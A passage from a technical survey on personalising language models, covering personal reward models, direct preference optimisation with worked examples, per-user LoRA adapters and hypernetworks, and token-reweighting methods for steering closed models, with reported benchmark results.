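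PReF also did better than instructions people wrote for themselves. After five choices, it won 76.7% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers, while PRISM participants' own instructions won 61.9%. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and many of the preferences in the data were simulated. The only test on real people had 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices for PReF to learn from and 15 to evaluate it. PReF's 67% win rate over GPT-4o had a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%, so it probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

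More shared rewards can describe people's preferences in more detail, but each adds a weight to estimate. With 40 choices from each user, PReF gained little from more than six shared rewards. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs. Few datasets have such overlap, and for PRISM the researchers had to fill in the missing judgements with simulated ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for storing a single best estimate of each weight without its uncertainty. PReF calculates uncertainty to choose the next question, but then scores answers as if the weights were exact. In the example above, the scorer would therefore treat weights based on six choices the same as weights based on six hundred.

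### Sorting people into groups

A simpler approach is to divide people into groups and learn one reward model for each group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose it because fine-tuning a separate language model for every person may be impractical, while fine-tuning one for each of a few groups is not. The procedure, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out step by step, starts with an initial reward model for each group and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

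1. Assign each person to the group whose reward model makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on the choices of its current members.

If the 60% who like brief answers and the 40% who like detailed ones are in separate groups, their preferences are no longer averaged together. A new person needs to make only enough choices to show which group fits them best.

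Nobody knows the right groups or how many there are. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) treats both as unknown, but it assumes that everyone in a group has exactly the same preferences, which is rarely true of real people. Park and colleagues show that choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off, because with few groups each reward model averages over people who differ, and with many each has little data to learn from.

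Grouping is a special case of reward factorisation in which each user puts all their weight on one of the shared rewards. Factorisation can also represent someone whose preferences fall between two groups, so it is the better choice for a scorer. Grouping is more useful when each version costs a lot to train or maintain, as when a firm wants two or three versions of its support assistant.

Some methods try to find groups in ordinary preference pairs, without a record of who made each choice. *MiCRo* (2025) learns several reward models from such data and weights them according to the prompt. This can capture preferences that split differently on medical questions than on poetry, but determining which side a user is on still requires some information about that user.

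Little evidence so far shows how well grouping works with real people. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 raters of Reddit summaries into two groups. The groups' reward models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the base model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, is small and old, so the experiment neither supports grouping nor rules it out.

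### How varied the other users must be

These methods learn from other people, so their predictions for a new user depend on how varied those people's preferences are. Suppose that fifty users all give brevity twice as much weight as examples. A model can learn from their choices how answers score on that combination, but not how they score on brevity and examples separately. It may then predict poorly for a new user who mainly wants examples, however many pairs of answers the fifty have judged. Park and colleagues proved that shared rewards carry over to a new person, but they assumed enough variety among users to prevent this problem.

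Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how varied the users' weights must be. Together, they must cover every direction in which an error in the shared rewards could change which answer ranks best. Errors in other directions don't change the system's recommendation. Covering every direction is therefore sufficient but not strictly necessary. With six shared rewards, it takes at least six users, none of whose weights is a mixture of the others'.

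Kang measures performance by regret, the total reward users lose over all interactions when the system's top answer is not the best one for them. If users vary enough, even a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they do not, every learner in a broad class can face a population for which regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. This growth can be slow, because the logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. With too little variety among users, a learner may therefore keep making mistakes, though less and less often.

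The theory also covers learning from a fixed set of choices. If those choices are varied enough, each tenfold reduction in expected regret takes the same number of additional choices, rather than ten times as many.

These results assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum, that every user has a clear favourite among the possible answers, and that the set of users stays the same. Kang's simulations satisfy such conditions by design, but real people are often nearly indifferent between two good answers. The theory gives a reason to recruit raters who differ from one another, but it doesn't predict how well a personalised scorer will work. Kang calls the evidence on this mixed, because in some studies reward models without personalisation do as well or better.

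### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) gives some support to that more sceptical view. This benchmark has 2,830 preference pairs built from LaMP-QA questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question comes with the asker's past posts and a list of criteria for what that person wants from the answer. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and a scorer passes if it rates the first higher.

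Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were much closer in general quality, but not equal. On society and culture, for example, the chosen answers scored 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a scorer could get some pairs right without using any information about the user.

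In the main test, general scorers received no information about the user. The table shows the accuracy of some of the scorers, and the result when Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria.

| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 7B, a general reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL, fine-tuned on Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
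| PAL, fine-tuned on Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the true criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best result without the criteria was 75.94%, from the same model that had written the answers. Most of the fine-tuned personalised scorers did worse than most of the general ones. PAL, which scores an answer by its distance from a user's ideal point, did no better than guessing. Several personalised scorers did no better than a simple classifier that reached 61–65% using only function words such as "the" and "of", a crude measure of style.

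The base model may explain part of this. A plain Bradley-Terry scorer trained on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 69–71%, about 10 points more than the same method on Llama 3.1 8B.

When Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's relevant past posts to the input of general scorers, accuracy fell because the scorers had never trained on such material. They then trained a separate model, the planner, to infer the person's probable criteria from the question and the posts. With these inferred criteria, the scorers recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. The near-perfect results with the true criteria suggest that the hard part is working out what a person wants, though high scores were to be expected because the answers had been written to meet or avoid those same criteria.

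The benchmark's main limitation is that it has only one question per user. VPL is designed to learn from several choices by the same person, and here it had none. Ma and colleagues adapted VPL to read a text description of the user instead, and they adapted PAL to predict a user's weights from their five most recent posts. They did not test LoRe or PReF. The poor results are therefore evidence against scorers that infer preferences from past posts, but they provide little evidence about a scorer fitted to twenty of a person's own choices.

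It is also unclear whether a good score on the benchmark leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models in two ways: to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and to fine-tune that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then judged the results against the personal criteria. The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for fine-tuning, where 1 means the same order. Two older benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below. With only six reward models, all of these correlations could easily have arisen by chance. InternLM2 7B came first on the benchmark and in both uses, but InternLM2 1.8B came last on the benchmark and second in both uses. Reward models therefore need to be tested on the task they will be used for.

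### Training a scorer for a closed model

Text-only access to a closed model is enough to train a personal scorer for it, because training uses only the text of prompts and answers and a record of which answers each person chose. The scorer can also be small. In one experiment, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used a scorer built on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 to select among ChatGPT-4's answers by best-of-N.

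A scorer trained only on other models' answers may score the closed model's style inaccurately, so it is sensible to include pairs of answers sampled from the closed model in the scorer's training data.

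## Training the weights on a person's preferences

A personal reward model can rank answers, but it leaves the language model unchanged. Getting the language model itself to write what a person likes requires changing its weights. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers the person wrote or chose. Preference training then teaches the model from the answers the person rejected as well.

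### Imitating preferred answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a prompt x and a good answer y is the negative log-probability of that answer:

loss = −log P(y | x)

The weights can be trained on answers that already exist, so the model does not have to write any. These can be emails the person wrote, drafts as edited by the person, or the chosen answer from each preference pair. Software scores each answer and adjusts the weights to make it more probable.

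Training a model to imitate the chosen answers ignores the rejected ones. Suppose someone chose a two-sentence explanation of encryption over a full page. The short answer is also accurate, polite and free of jargon, and training on it makes all of these features more likely, along with brevity. If the full page shared the other features, only comparing the two answers shows that the person cared about length.

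Imitation is still a useful first stage, because preference training works best when the starting model could plausibly have written the answers in the pairs. If a different model wrote those answers, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) recommends first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred ones, so that it becomes more likely to write similar answers.

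### From a penalised reward to direct preference optimisation

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning against a reward model, which here would be a personal one. As in pooled training, a penalty discourages the language model from moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(P(y | x) ‖ P₀(y | x))

where P is the model in training, P₀ and β are the starting model and the penalty strength as before, and the average E runs over answers sampled from P. An advantage for personalisation is that the reward model can score answers the person has never seen, so a few dozen choices can guide training on thousands of answers. But the procedure involves several models and constant sampling, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

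Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The best model has the same form as in pooled training, P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, and there are far too many.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).
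3. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the two language models:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y₁ | x) / P₀(y₁ | x)) − log(P(y₂ | x) / P₀(y₂ | x))])

where y₁ is the chosen answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The expression inside σ is called the margin. An answer's reward is now β times the change in its log-probability since training began, plus a term that makes no difference to the comparison.

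In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. They trained on pooled preferences. The loss is the same when all the pairs come from one person, but DPO then has only those pairs to learn from. Someone with few pairs can first train a personal reward model and use it to label more pairs.

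### One pair, worked through

Suppose that training is under way on the encryption pair, and the log-probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | Starting model | Model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences (chosen) | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| A full page (rejected) | −400 | −403 | −3 |

The chosen answer is now about 7 times more probable than before training, and the rejected one about 20 times less probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training both log-ratios were 0, so the loss was 0.69.

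The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor β × (1 − σ(margin)) scales both changes. It is 0.038 here and was 0.05 at the start, because a pair counts for less as the margin between its two answers grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −3 and −8 would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer would have become 20 times less probable. The lost probability would have gone to other answers that the person never judged. The log-ratio of the chosen answers is therefore worth recording during training, along with the loss.

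### Which steps need the weights

Each update requires four log-probabilities and a gradient.

| Quantity or step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| log P₀ of the chosen and rejected answers | Scoring two given texts with the starting model, once |
| log P of the chosen and rejected answers | Scoring two given texts with the model in training, at every update |
| Margin and loss | Arithmetic on the four numbers above |
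| Gradient of the loss | The weights and activations |
| Update | Permission to change the weights, or an adapter attached to them |

Text-only access is not enough even for the first row, because sampling gives only a rough and expensive estimate of a text's probability. Access to log-probabilities for output tokens helps a little. If the closed model writes both answers, the customer can get log P₀ by saving their log-probabilities as they are generated. But the remaining rows concern a model whose weights are changing, which the customer doesn't have.

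The gradient is the harder obstacle. Software computes it by working backwards from the loss through the model's layers, using the weights and activations at each layer, and the model's text output reveals neither. For example, reordering the units inside a layer changes its weight matrices but not the model's answers, so no number of sampled answers could identify the weights. A provider's fine-tuning service avoids this problem only because the provider computes the gradient itself.

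Some training methods avoid gradients. Liu and colleagues mention PocketLLM, which fine-tunes models on phones with little memory by changing the weights slightly at random and checking whether the loss falls. This still requires changing the weights and scoring given texts, so it cannot be used to train a closed model.

### Low-rank adaptation and what it costs to store

Training every weight would leave each person with a full copy of the model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 14,000 TB for a million people. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation to avoid this. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

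W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank is 8, then B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The correction is then zero, so the personalised model starts out identical to the generic one.

The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 8, the correction can respond to only eight combinations of the layer's inputs. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, although they were adapting the model to tasks rather than people.

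As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the correction for one matrix contains rank × (inputs + outputs) numbers. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model corrects two square matrices in each of 32 layers:

- One matrix takes 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.
- All 64 matrices take 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, or about 4.2 million.
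- At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, that is about 8.4 MB per person.
- A million people need about 8.4 TB.

An adapter therefore takes little storage, but training it still needs a machine that can hold the whole model, because the gradient for the adapter passes back through the fixed weights. Training only the adapter saves memory mainly because the optimiser, the software that applies the updates, keeps running averages only for the weights it trains. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

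After training, the operator can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the model runs as fast as before, but that copy then suits only one person. Keeping the adapters separate takes slightly more computation but lets one copy of the main model serve many people at once.

### One adapter per person

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each person an adapter of exactly this size. They called their method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training a small number of extra weights. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on other people's data to do the task, then trained an adapter on each person's history. OPPU uses supervised fine-tuning on what people did, rather than preference pairs that record what they said they preferred.

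Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on seven tasks from LaMP, the benchmark built from things people had already written or chosen. For each task, they picked the 100 people with the longest histories. The table compares the model before and after adding the personal adapter, with no personal information in the prompt.

| Task and metric | Test items | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
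| Film tag, accuracy | 3,302 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| News category, accuracy | 6,033 | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Which paper an author cited, accuracy | 123 | 65.9% | 68.3% |
| Star rating, average error | 112 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 6,275 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 107 | 0.476 | 0.519 |
| Tweet in the author's style, ROUGE-1 | 109 | 0.527 | 0.539 |

The film tags are the best evidence, since the adapters got about 400 more of them right. On citations, the adapters gave only three more correct answers, and on star ratings they reduced the total error from 25 stars to 20 across 112 reviews. The improvement on writing tasks was small except on paper titles, and there were only 107 of those.

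An adapter can also learn from history that does not closely match the request. When Tan and colleagues trained only on each author's 100 least relevant papers, the score for titles fell from 0.519 to 0.493, still above the 0.476 without an adapter.

Two later papers tested OPPU on newer models as a baseline for their own methods. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5 7B. OPPU raised average accuracy on three labelling tasks from 50.5% for the generic model to 56.8%. An adapter trained on the task without any personal information reached 52.2%, so part of the gain may come from learning the task. OPPU did worse than the generic model on paraphrased tweets and on writing about a given topic.

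*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OPPU on Qwen3 8B. OPPU raised accuracy on film tags from 37.5% to 42.5% and cut the average error on star ratings from 0.516 to 0.347, but made almost no difference to ROUGE-1 for paper titles and tweets. OPPU was a rival method in this paper, so the researchers had less reason to tune it carefully, but their results fit the original ones. In both, personal adapters helped a model predict people's labels and ratings more reliably than they helped it write like them.

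### Sharing and merging

Training a separate adapter for everyone takes time, and nobody benefits from anyone else's. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, put the cost of one OPPU adapter for star ratings at about 20 minutes on a single graphics card and 17 MB, which is what 4.2 million numbers take up at 32 bits each. Their method, Per-Pcs, builds a new user's adapter from parts of existing ones:

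1. Sort people into 50 clusters by their histories, and train a full adapter for the most active person in each cluster who agrees to share.
2. Split each adapter into pieces, one for each matrix it corrects. For each piece, train a gate, a list of numbers that indicates which activations the piece suits.
3. Run the new user's history through the model. At each layer, select the pieces whose gates best match the activations, and average them, with more weight on the better matches.

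Building a new user's adapter requires no gradients, but it requires an open-weight model because step 3 reads activations. Per-Pcs stores only a list of pieces and their weights for each user. It needed 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation than OPPU, and kept an average of 99.28% of OPPU's performance on the labelling and rating tasks.

That percentage compares total scores, which include what the model could do without personalisation. On film tags, accuracy was 34.0% without personalisation, 41.0% with Per-Pcs and 46.3% with OPPU. Per-Pcs therefore kept a little over half of OPPU's gain on film tags, and all of it on star ratings.

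Another approach trains a model for each wish and merges the models when someone wants several wishes at once. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used three pairs of opposite wishes: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 judged which answers met each wish, and reinforcement learning produced one model per wish. To serve a person who wants simple, thorough and friendly answers, software takes a weighted average of the three models' weights:

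W = w₁ × W₁ + w₂ × W₂ + w₃ × W₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

With three pairs of wishes, six trained models cover all eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024. The disadvantage is that when three models are combined with equal weights, each wish contributes only a third of the change that its own training made.

Jang and colleagues compared merging with stating the preferences in an untuned model's prompt. Across 50 prompts and all eight combinations of preferences, the merged models won 55% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 62.5% of those judged by people, excluding ties. The researchers also compared merging with training a single model on all the combinations. GPT-4 slightly preferred merging, but people preferred the single model 56% of the time. Merging therefore seems to reduce quality somewhat, and makes most sense when there are too many combinations to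 train on.

### One model with a user vector

A single language model can also serve everyone if it receives a user vector along with the request, much as a personal reward model does. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) places a few learned vectors for each user in front of the prompt, in the same form that the model uses for tokens. Training uses a mixture of two DPO losses:

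loss = α × (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors)

Both parts use the same preference pairs. The generic vectors encode what people's preferences have in common, and the model uses them for anyone it has no data on. A new user who has written a description of their preferences can add it as text. Ten vectors of width 4096 contain 40,960 numbers, or about 82 KB at 16 bits each, which is a hundredth of the size of the adapter above.

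Song and colleagues compute the user vector from a written profile instead, so adding a new user requires no training. Their method, PsPLUG, also creates preference pairs, using text the user wrote as the chosen answer and the generic model's answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. Anyone with a user's history can make pairs this way without asking the user to judge anything.

But such pairs also contain every difference between human and machine writing, so a model could learn to sound human without learning the particular person's style. Swapping in another person's profile would test this, because a model that has learned individual styles should then do worse.

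PsPLUG raised ROUGE-1 from 0.497 to 0.523 on tweets and from 0.426 to 0.463 on paper titles. It also has a strength setting that multiplies the user vector. A value of 0 turns the vector off, and values above 1 exaggerate its effect. The setting can be changed for each request without retraining.

### Generating an adapter from a history

Since 2025, researchers have also trained hypernetworks, which are networks that produce another network's weights, to turn a person's history directly into an adapter. In Profile-to-PEFT (Tan et al., 2025), a language model first summarises the user's history. A second model turns the summary and a few relevant past items into a list of numbers, from which the hypernetwork produces matrices A and B for each layer. Training on many users adjusts the hypernetwork so that its adapters predict what each person did next.

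The hypernetwork generated an adapter in 0.57 seconds, whereas training one took about 20 seconds. Training the hypernetwork itself took about seven and a half hours, but the time saved would make up for this after about 1,450 users. Generated adapters also did slightly better than OPPU on average, with 58.0% accuracy on labelling tasks against 56.8%. Increasing the variety of training users helped, while increasing their number barely did, as the theory of shared rewards would suggest.

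It is less clear how personal these adapters are. Tan and colleagues tested them on users unlike those in training, and accuracy was 58.1% with the right profiles. Shuffling the profiles lowered it to 53.5%, close to the generic model's 53.2%, but using a random user profile lowered it only to 57.0%. This suggests that much of the gain did not depend on having the right person's profile.

Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. They designed their hypernetwork for phones, which can run a small model but lack the memory to train it. They gave the hypernetwork eight examples of each person's writing and compared it with an adapter trained on the same eight examples, using two small Gemma models to write Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The baseline was one adapter shared by everybody.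 The ranges cover eight combinations of model, task and rank.

| Method | Users whose loss improved | Users whose ROUGE-1 improved | Average gain in ROUGE-1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the user's examples | 94–100% | 50–60% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Generated adapter | 5–98% | 70–87% | 0.7–1.4 |

The generated adapters helped more people, although the average gain was small. When Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork another person's examples for the review task, ROUGE-1 fell from 34.1 to 31.9, below the shared adapter's 33.1, so the hypernetwork was using information about the individual. On the paper-title task, the hypernetwork improved the score for only 51–55% of people.

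A hypernetwork relates a new person to the people in its training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve unusual people poorly, and think that only training on such a person's own data would help that person much. They did not test this.

### Failures and their signs

The table above also shows that a lower loss does not guarantee better writing. Training on a person's own examples lowered the loss on new text for nearly everyone, but it made the model's writing more like the person's for only slightly more than half of them. Anyone who trains an adapter should therefore check the loss and also compare the adapted model's answers with the generic model's.

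**Overfitting to few examples.** A person who gives 20 preference pairs can't show the limits of each preference. In an extreme case, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* simulated ten users, three of whom always chose the shorter of two summaries. The tuned model gave those three users empty summaries, although the training data contained none. A real person who prefers short summaries would still want some text. But the Bradley-Terry formula treats someone who always chooses the shorter answer as having an unlimited preference for brevity, which makes an empty summary the correct result.

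Output more extreme than anything the person chose, such as answers shorter than the shortest one they liked, is a sign that training has gone too far. Adding pairs in which the person rejects an answer for being too short would mark the limit. A more general check is to keep some of the person's pairs out of training and measure the loss on them. If that loss starts to rise while the loss on the training pairs keeps falling, the model is memorising and training should stop.

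**Effects on unrelated requests.** An adapter takes part in every calculation, whatever the person asks. *User as Engram* (2026) finds that adapters trained on a user's facts alter text unrelated to the user. The model can also repeat the facts more easily than it can reason with them. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports that personal adapters capture style well but confidently make up facts about the user when the history lacks the information. These findings favour using an adapter for style and putting facts in the prompt. Asking the personalised model about things the history does not mention can show whether it invents facts.

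Training on narrow data can make a model worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), low-rank adaptation learns less new material than training all the weights, but also disturbs existing behaviour less. However, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed forgetting with low-rank adapters too.

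Following instructions may be one of the first skills to decline when a model is fine-tuned on a person's preferences. Running the same general tasks with and without the adapter is a practical way to check for this. The tests should include some harmful requests, because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. The usual remedy is to mix general examples into the personal training data, a method called replay.

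**Conflict with explicit instructions.** People sometimes ask for a style different from their usual one, such as a warm or critical tone. Song and colleagues found that these instructions could override the personal features that earlier methods had added, so the answers no longer sounded like the user. Requests for a warm or critical tone did more damage than requests to be concise. A test without style instructions would miss this failure.

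**Stale adapters.** OPPU trains on a person's whole history, including preferences the person has since dropped. Tan and colleagues list conflicts within a history as an unsolved problem. A success rate that falls on recent choices but not on older ones is a sign that the person's tastes have changed. Retraining with more weight on recent examples may help, but it leaves less data to learn from.

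A new base model causes a different problem, because training fitted the correction BA to one particular W₀. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the adapter cannot be attached. If the dimensions match, the adapter will run, but its effect may differ because the weights around it have changed. Its owner should test it again and expect to retrain it, which is possible only if they kept the preference pairs and the history. At 20 seconds each, retraining adapters for a million people would take one machine about 231 days. A hypernetwork could regenerate them in about a week, once it had been retrained for the new model.

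## Steering a fixed model through its probabilities and activations

An operator can also personalise a model while it writes, without training its weights. At each token, software adjusts either the scores used to choose the next token or the activations inside the model. The adjustment lasts only for that answer, so one copy of the model can serve everybody, and the operator can vary the strength of the adjustment from one request to the next.

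### Reweighting tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. Token reweighting first adds a shift, d, to each score, so the new probabilities are

P′(token) ∝ P(token) × exp(α × d(token))

where P is the generic model's probability and α sets the strength. With α at 0, nothing changes. The hard part is finding shifts that suit both the person and the text written so far.

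Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, get the shifts from two small models, a method they call proxy tuning. One is a small open-weight model in its original form, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning. For each token,

d = score from the tuned small model − score from the untuned small model

The subtraction removes what the small model would have written without tuning and leaves the effect of the tuning. If the tuning was direct preference optimisation on one person's preference pairs, d is, up to a constant, the log-ratio used to calculate that method's reward. Proxy tuning then applies the small model's learned reward to the large model's predictions one token at a time.

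Suppose someone dislikes being complimented on their questions, and a small model has learned this from their preference pairs. They ask a large model how encryption works, and it has three candidates for the first token of its answer.

| First token | Score | Probability | Shift | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Encryption" | 2.0 | 36% | +1.5 | 3.5 | 86% |
| "Great", as in "Great question!" | 2.5 | 59% | −1.0 | 1.5 | 12% |
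| "So" | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The shifts raise the probability of "Encryption" from 36% to 86%. At half strength it would be 65%, and at double strength 98%.

Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on general chat training rather than on one person's preferences. They steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with a pair of 7B models, which closed an average of 88% of the performance gap between it and the developer's chat version. The win rate on open-ended instructions rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat version's 90.4%, but accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, well short of the chat version's 51.8%.

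The tokens whose probability rose most on a test of truthfulness were largely stylistic, such as "Additionally" and "While". This result is encouraging for personalisation, since many preferences concern style. But a commercial assistant has already been trained for chat, so the experiment does not show how much one person's preferences would add.

Testing the small tuned model on its own is also worthwhile, because the large model may add computation with little benefit. When Liu and colleagues steered the 70B model with a 7B model trained for programming, the combination scored 70.7% on one coding benchmark and 50.6% on another. The small model alone scored 68.9% and 53.6%.

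Proxy tuning needs the large model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step. Log-probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the scores by the same amount for every token. A short list of likely tokens is not enough, since tuning may make a token likely that the large model would hardly ever choose. For example, a small model learned from its training data to put four hash signs before the final answer to an arithmetic problem, and more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers then did the same.

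The models must also divide text into the same tokens, or the shifts can't be applied. Liu and colleagues point out that some developers of closed models publish their vocabularies, so a small model could use the same one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead combines the models' predictions byte by byte, so their tokens need not match. When two 1B models from a different family, OLMo 2, were used to steer Llama 3.1 8B this way, the result consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

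Finally, the software must be able to pick each token and have the large model continue from it. If the large model runs on a provider's machines and the small ones on the customer's, a 200-token answer takes 200 requests.

### The transition-matrix method

Proxy tuning trains the small model without reference to the large one. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it on the large model's mistakes. The method treats the closed model as if it had learned from a corrupted copy of the text the customer wants. A transition matrix would describe the corruption by giving the probability of each correct token turning into any other.

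With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have 10 billion entries, far too many to learn from a few hundred examples. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal, which leaves one multiplier for each token. A small language model, which they call the reweighting model, calculates these multipliers afresh at every step from the text so far. The combined probability is

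P′(token) ∝ b(token) × r(token)

where b is the closed model's probability and r is the multiplier. This is the same rule as in proxy tuning, with r in place of exp(α × d).

To train the reweighting model, software runs each target text through both models, multiplies their probabilities, and measures how probable the combination makes the correct next token. It then updates only the reweighting model, without passing gradients through the closed model. But training still needs the closed model's probabilities for text the customer supplies, as well as for text the closed model generates.

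Hiranandani and colleagues tested the Plugin method on four writing tasks: describing restaurants from a list of attributes, turning facts into sentences, writing a sentence that uses given concepts, and writing Adidas product descriptions. The Adidas task is a clear example of a use case with its own style. The table gives ROUGE-L scores with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model.

| Task | Plain prompt | Three examples in the prompt | Plugin | LoRA adapter |
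|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.535 |
| Facts | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.487 | 0.473 |
| Concepts | 0.249 | 0.312 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Adidas products | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.176 | 0.182 |

Plugin scored about as well as an adapter, which requires access to the model's weights. It beat prompting with three examples by a large margin on one task and by small margins on the others. Three people compared 100 pairs of Adidas product descriptions and judged Plugin's description closer to the real one 81% of the time. They were judging resemblance, so the result doesn't show which description they would rather read.

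The "closed" models in these experiments were GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, open-weight models that the researchers treated as closed. Both follow examples in a prompt less well than current commercial models, so reweighting's lead over prompting could shrink or disappear with a stronger model. Hiranandani and colleagues also expect reweighting to work less well on tasks that require complex reasoning, because it doesn't change the model's internal calculations.

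The lay summary of *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* proposes that providers offer a "logit mode", which would let customers adapt a model's vocabulary and tone while its weights stay secret. To support Plugin, this mode would have to return scores for all 100,000 or so tokens at every position, including positions in text the customer supplies. Some services currently return only the top five log-probabilities.

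### Decoding for one person

A personal reward model can also supply the shifts. At each step, software adds each of the most likely next tokens to the text so far, and raises a token's score if the reward model rates the result highly. A drawback is that the reward model has to rate unfinished answers, although it is usually trained on choices between finished ones.

A person's preferences may also change with the topic. *EXACT* (2026) learns explicit preference attributes from a person's choices between pairs of answers, and reports its clearest advantage over other decoding methods when the prompts are varied. *T-POP* (2025) personalises answers using preference feedback given while the model is in use.

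There are better figures for PsPLUG, the method by Song and colleagues that puts learned user vectors in front of the prompt. It intervenes at the model's input rather than at its output, but it too leaves the main model fixed. The comparison with a written profile in the prompt shows how much this access added on real people's histories:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | With a written profile | With PsPLUG |
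|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper an author cited, accuracy | 51.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
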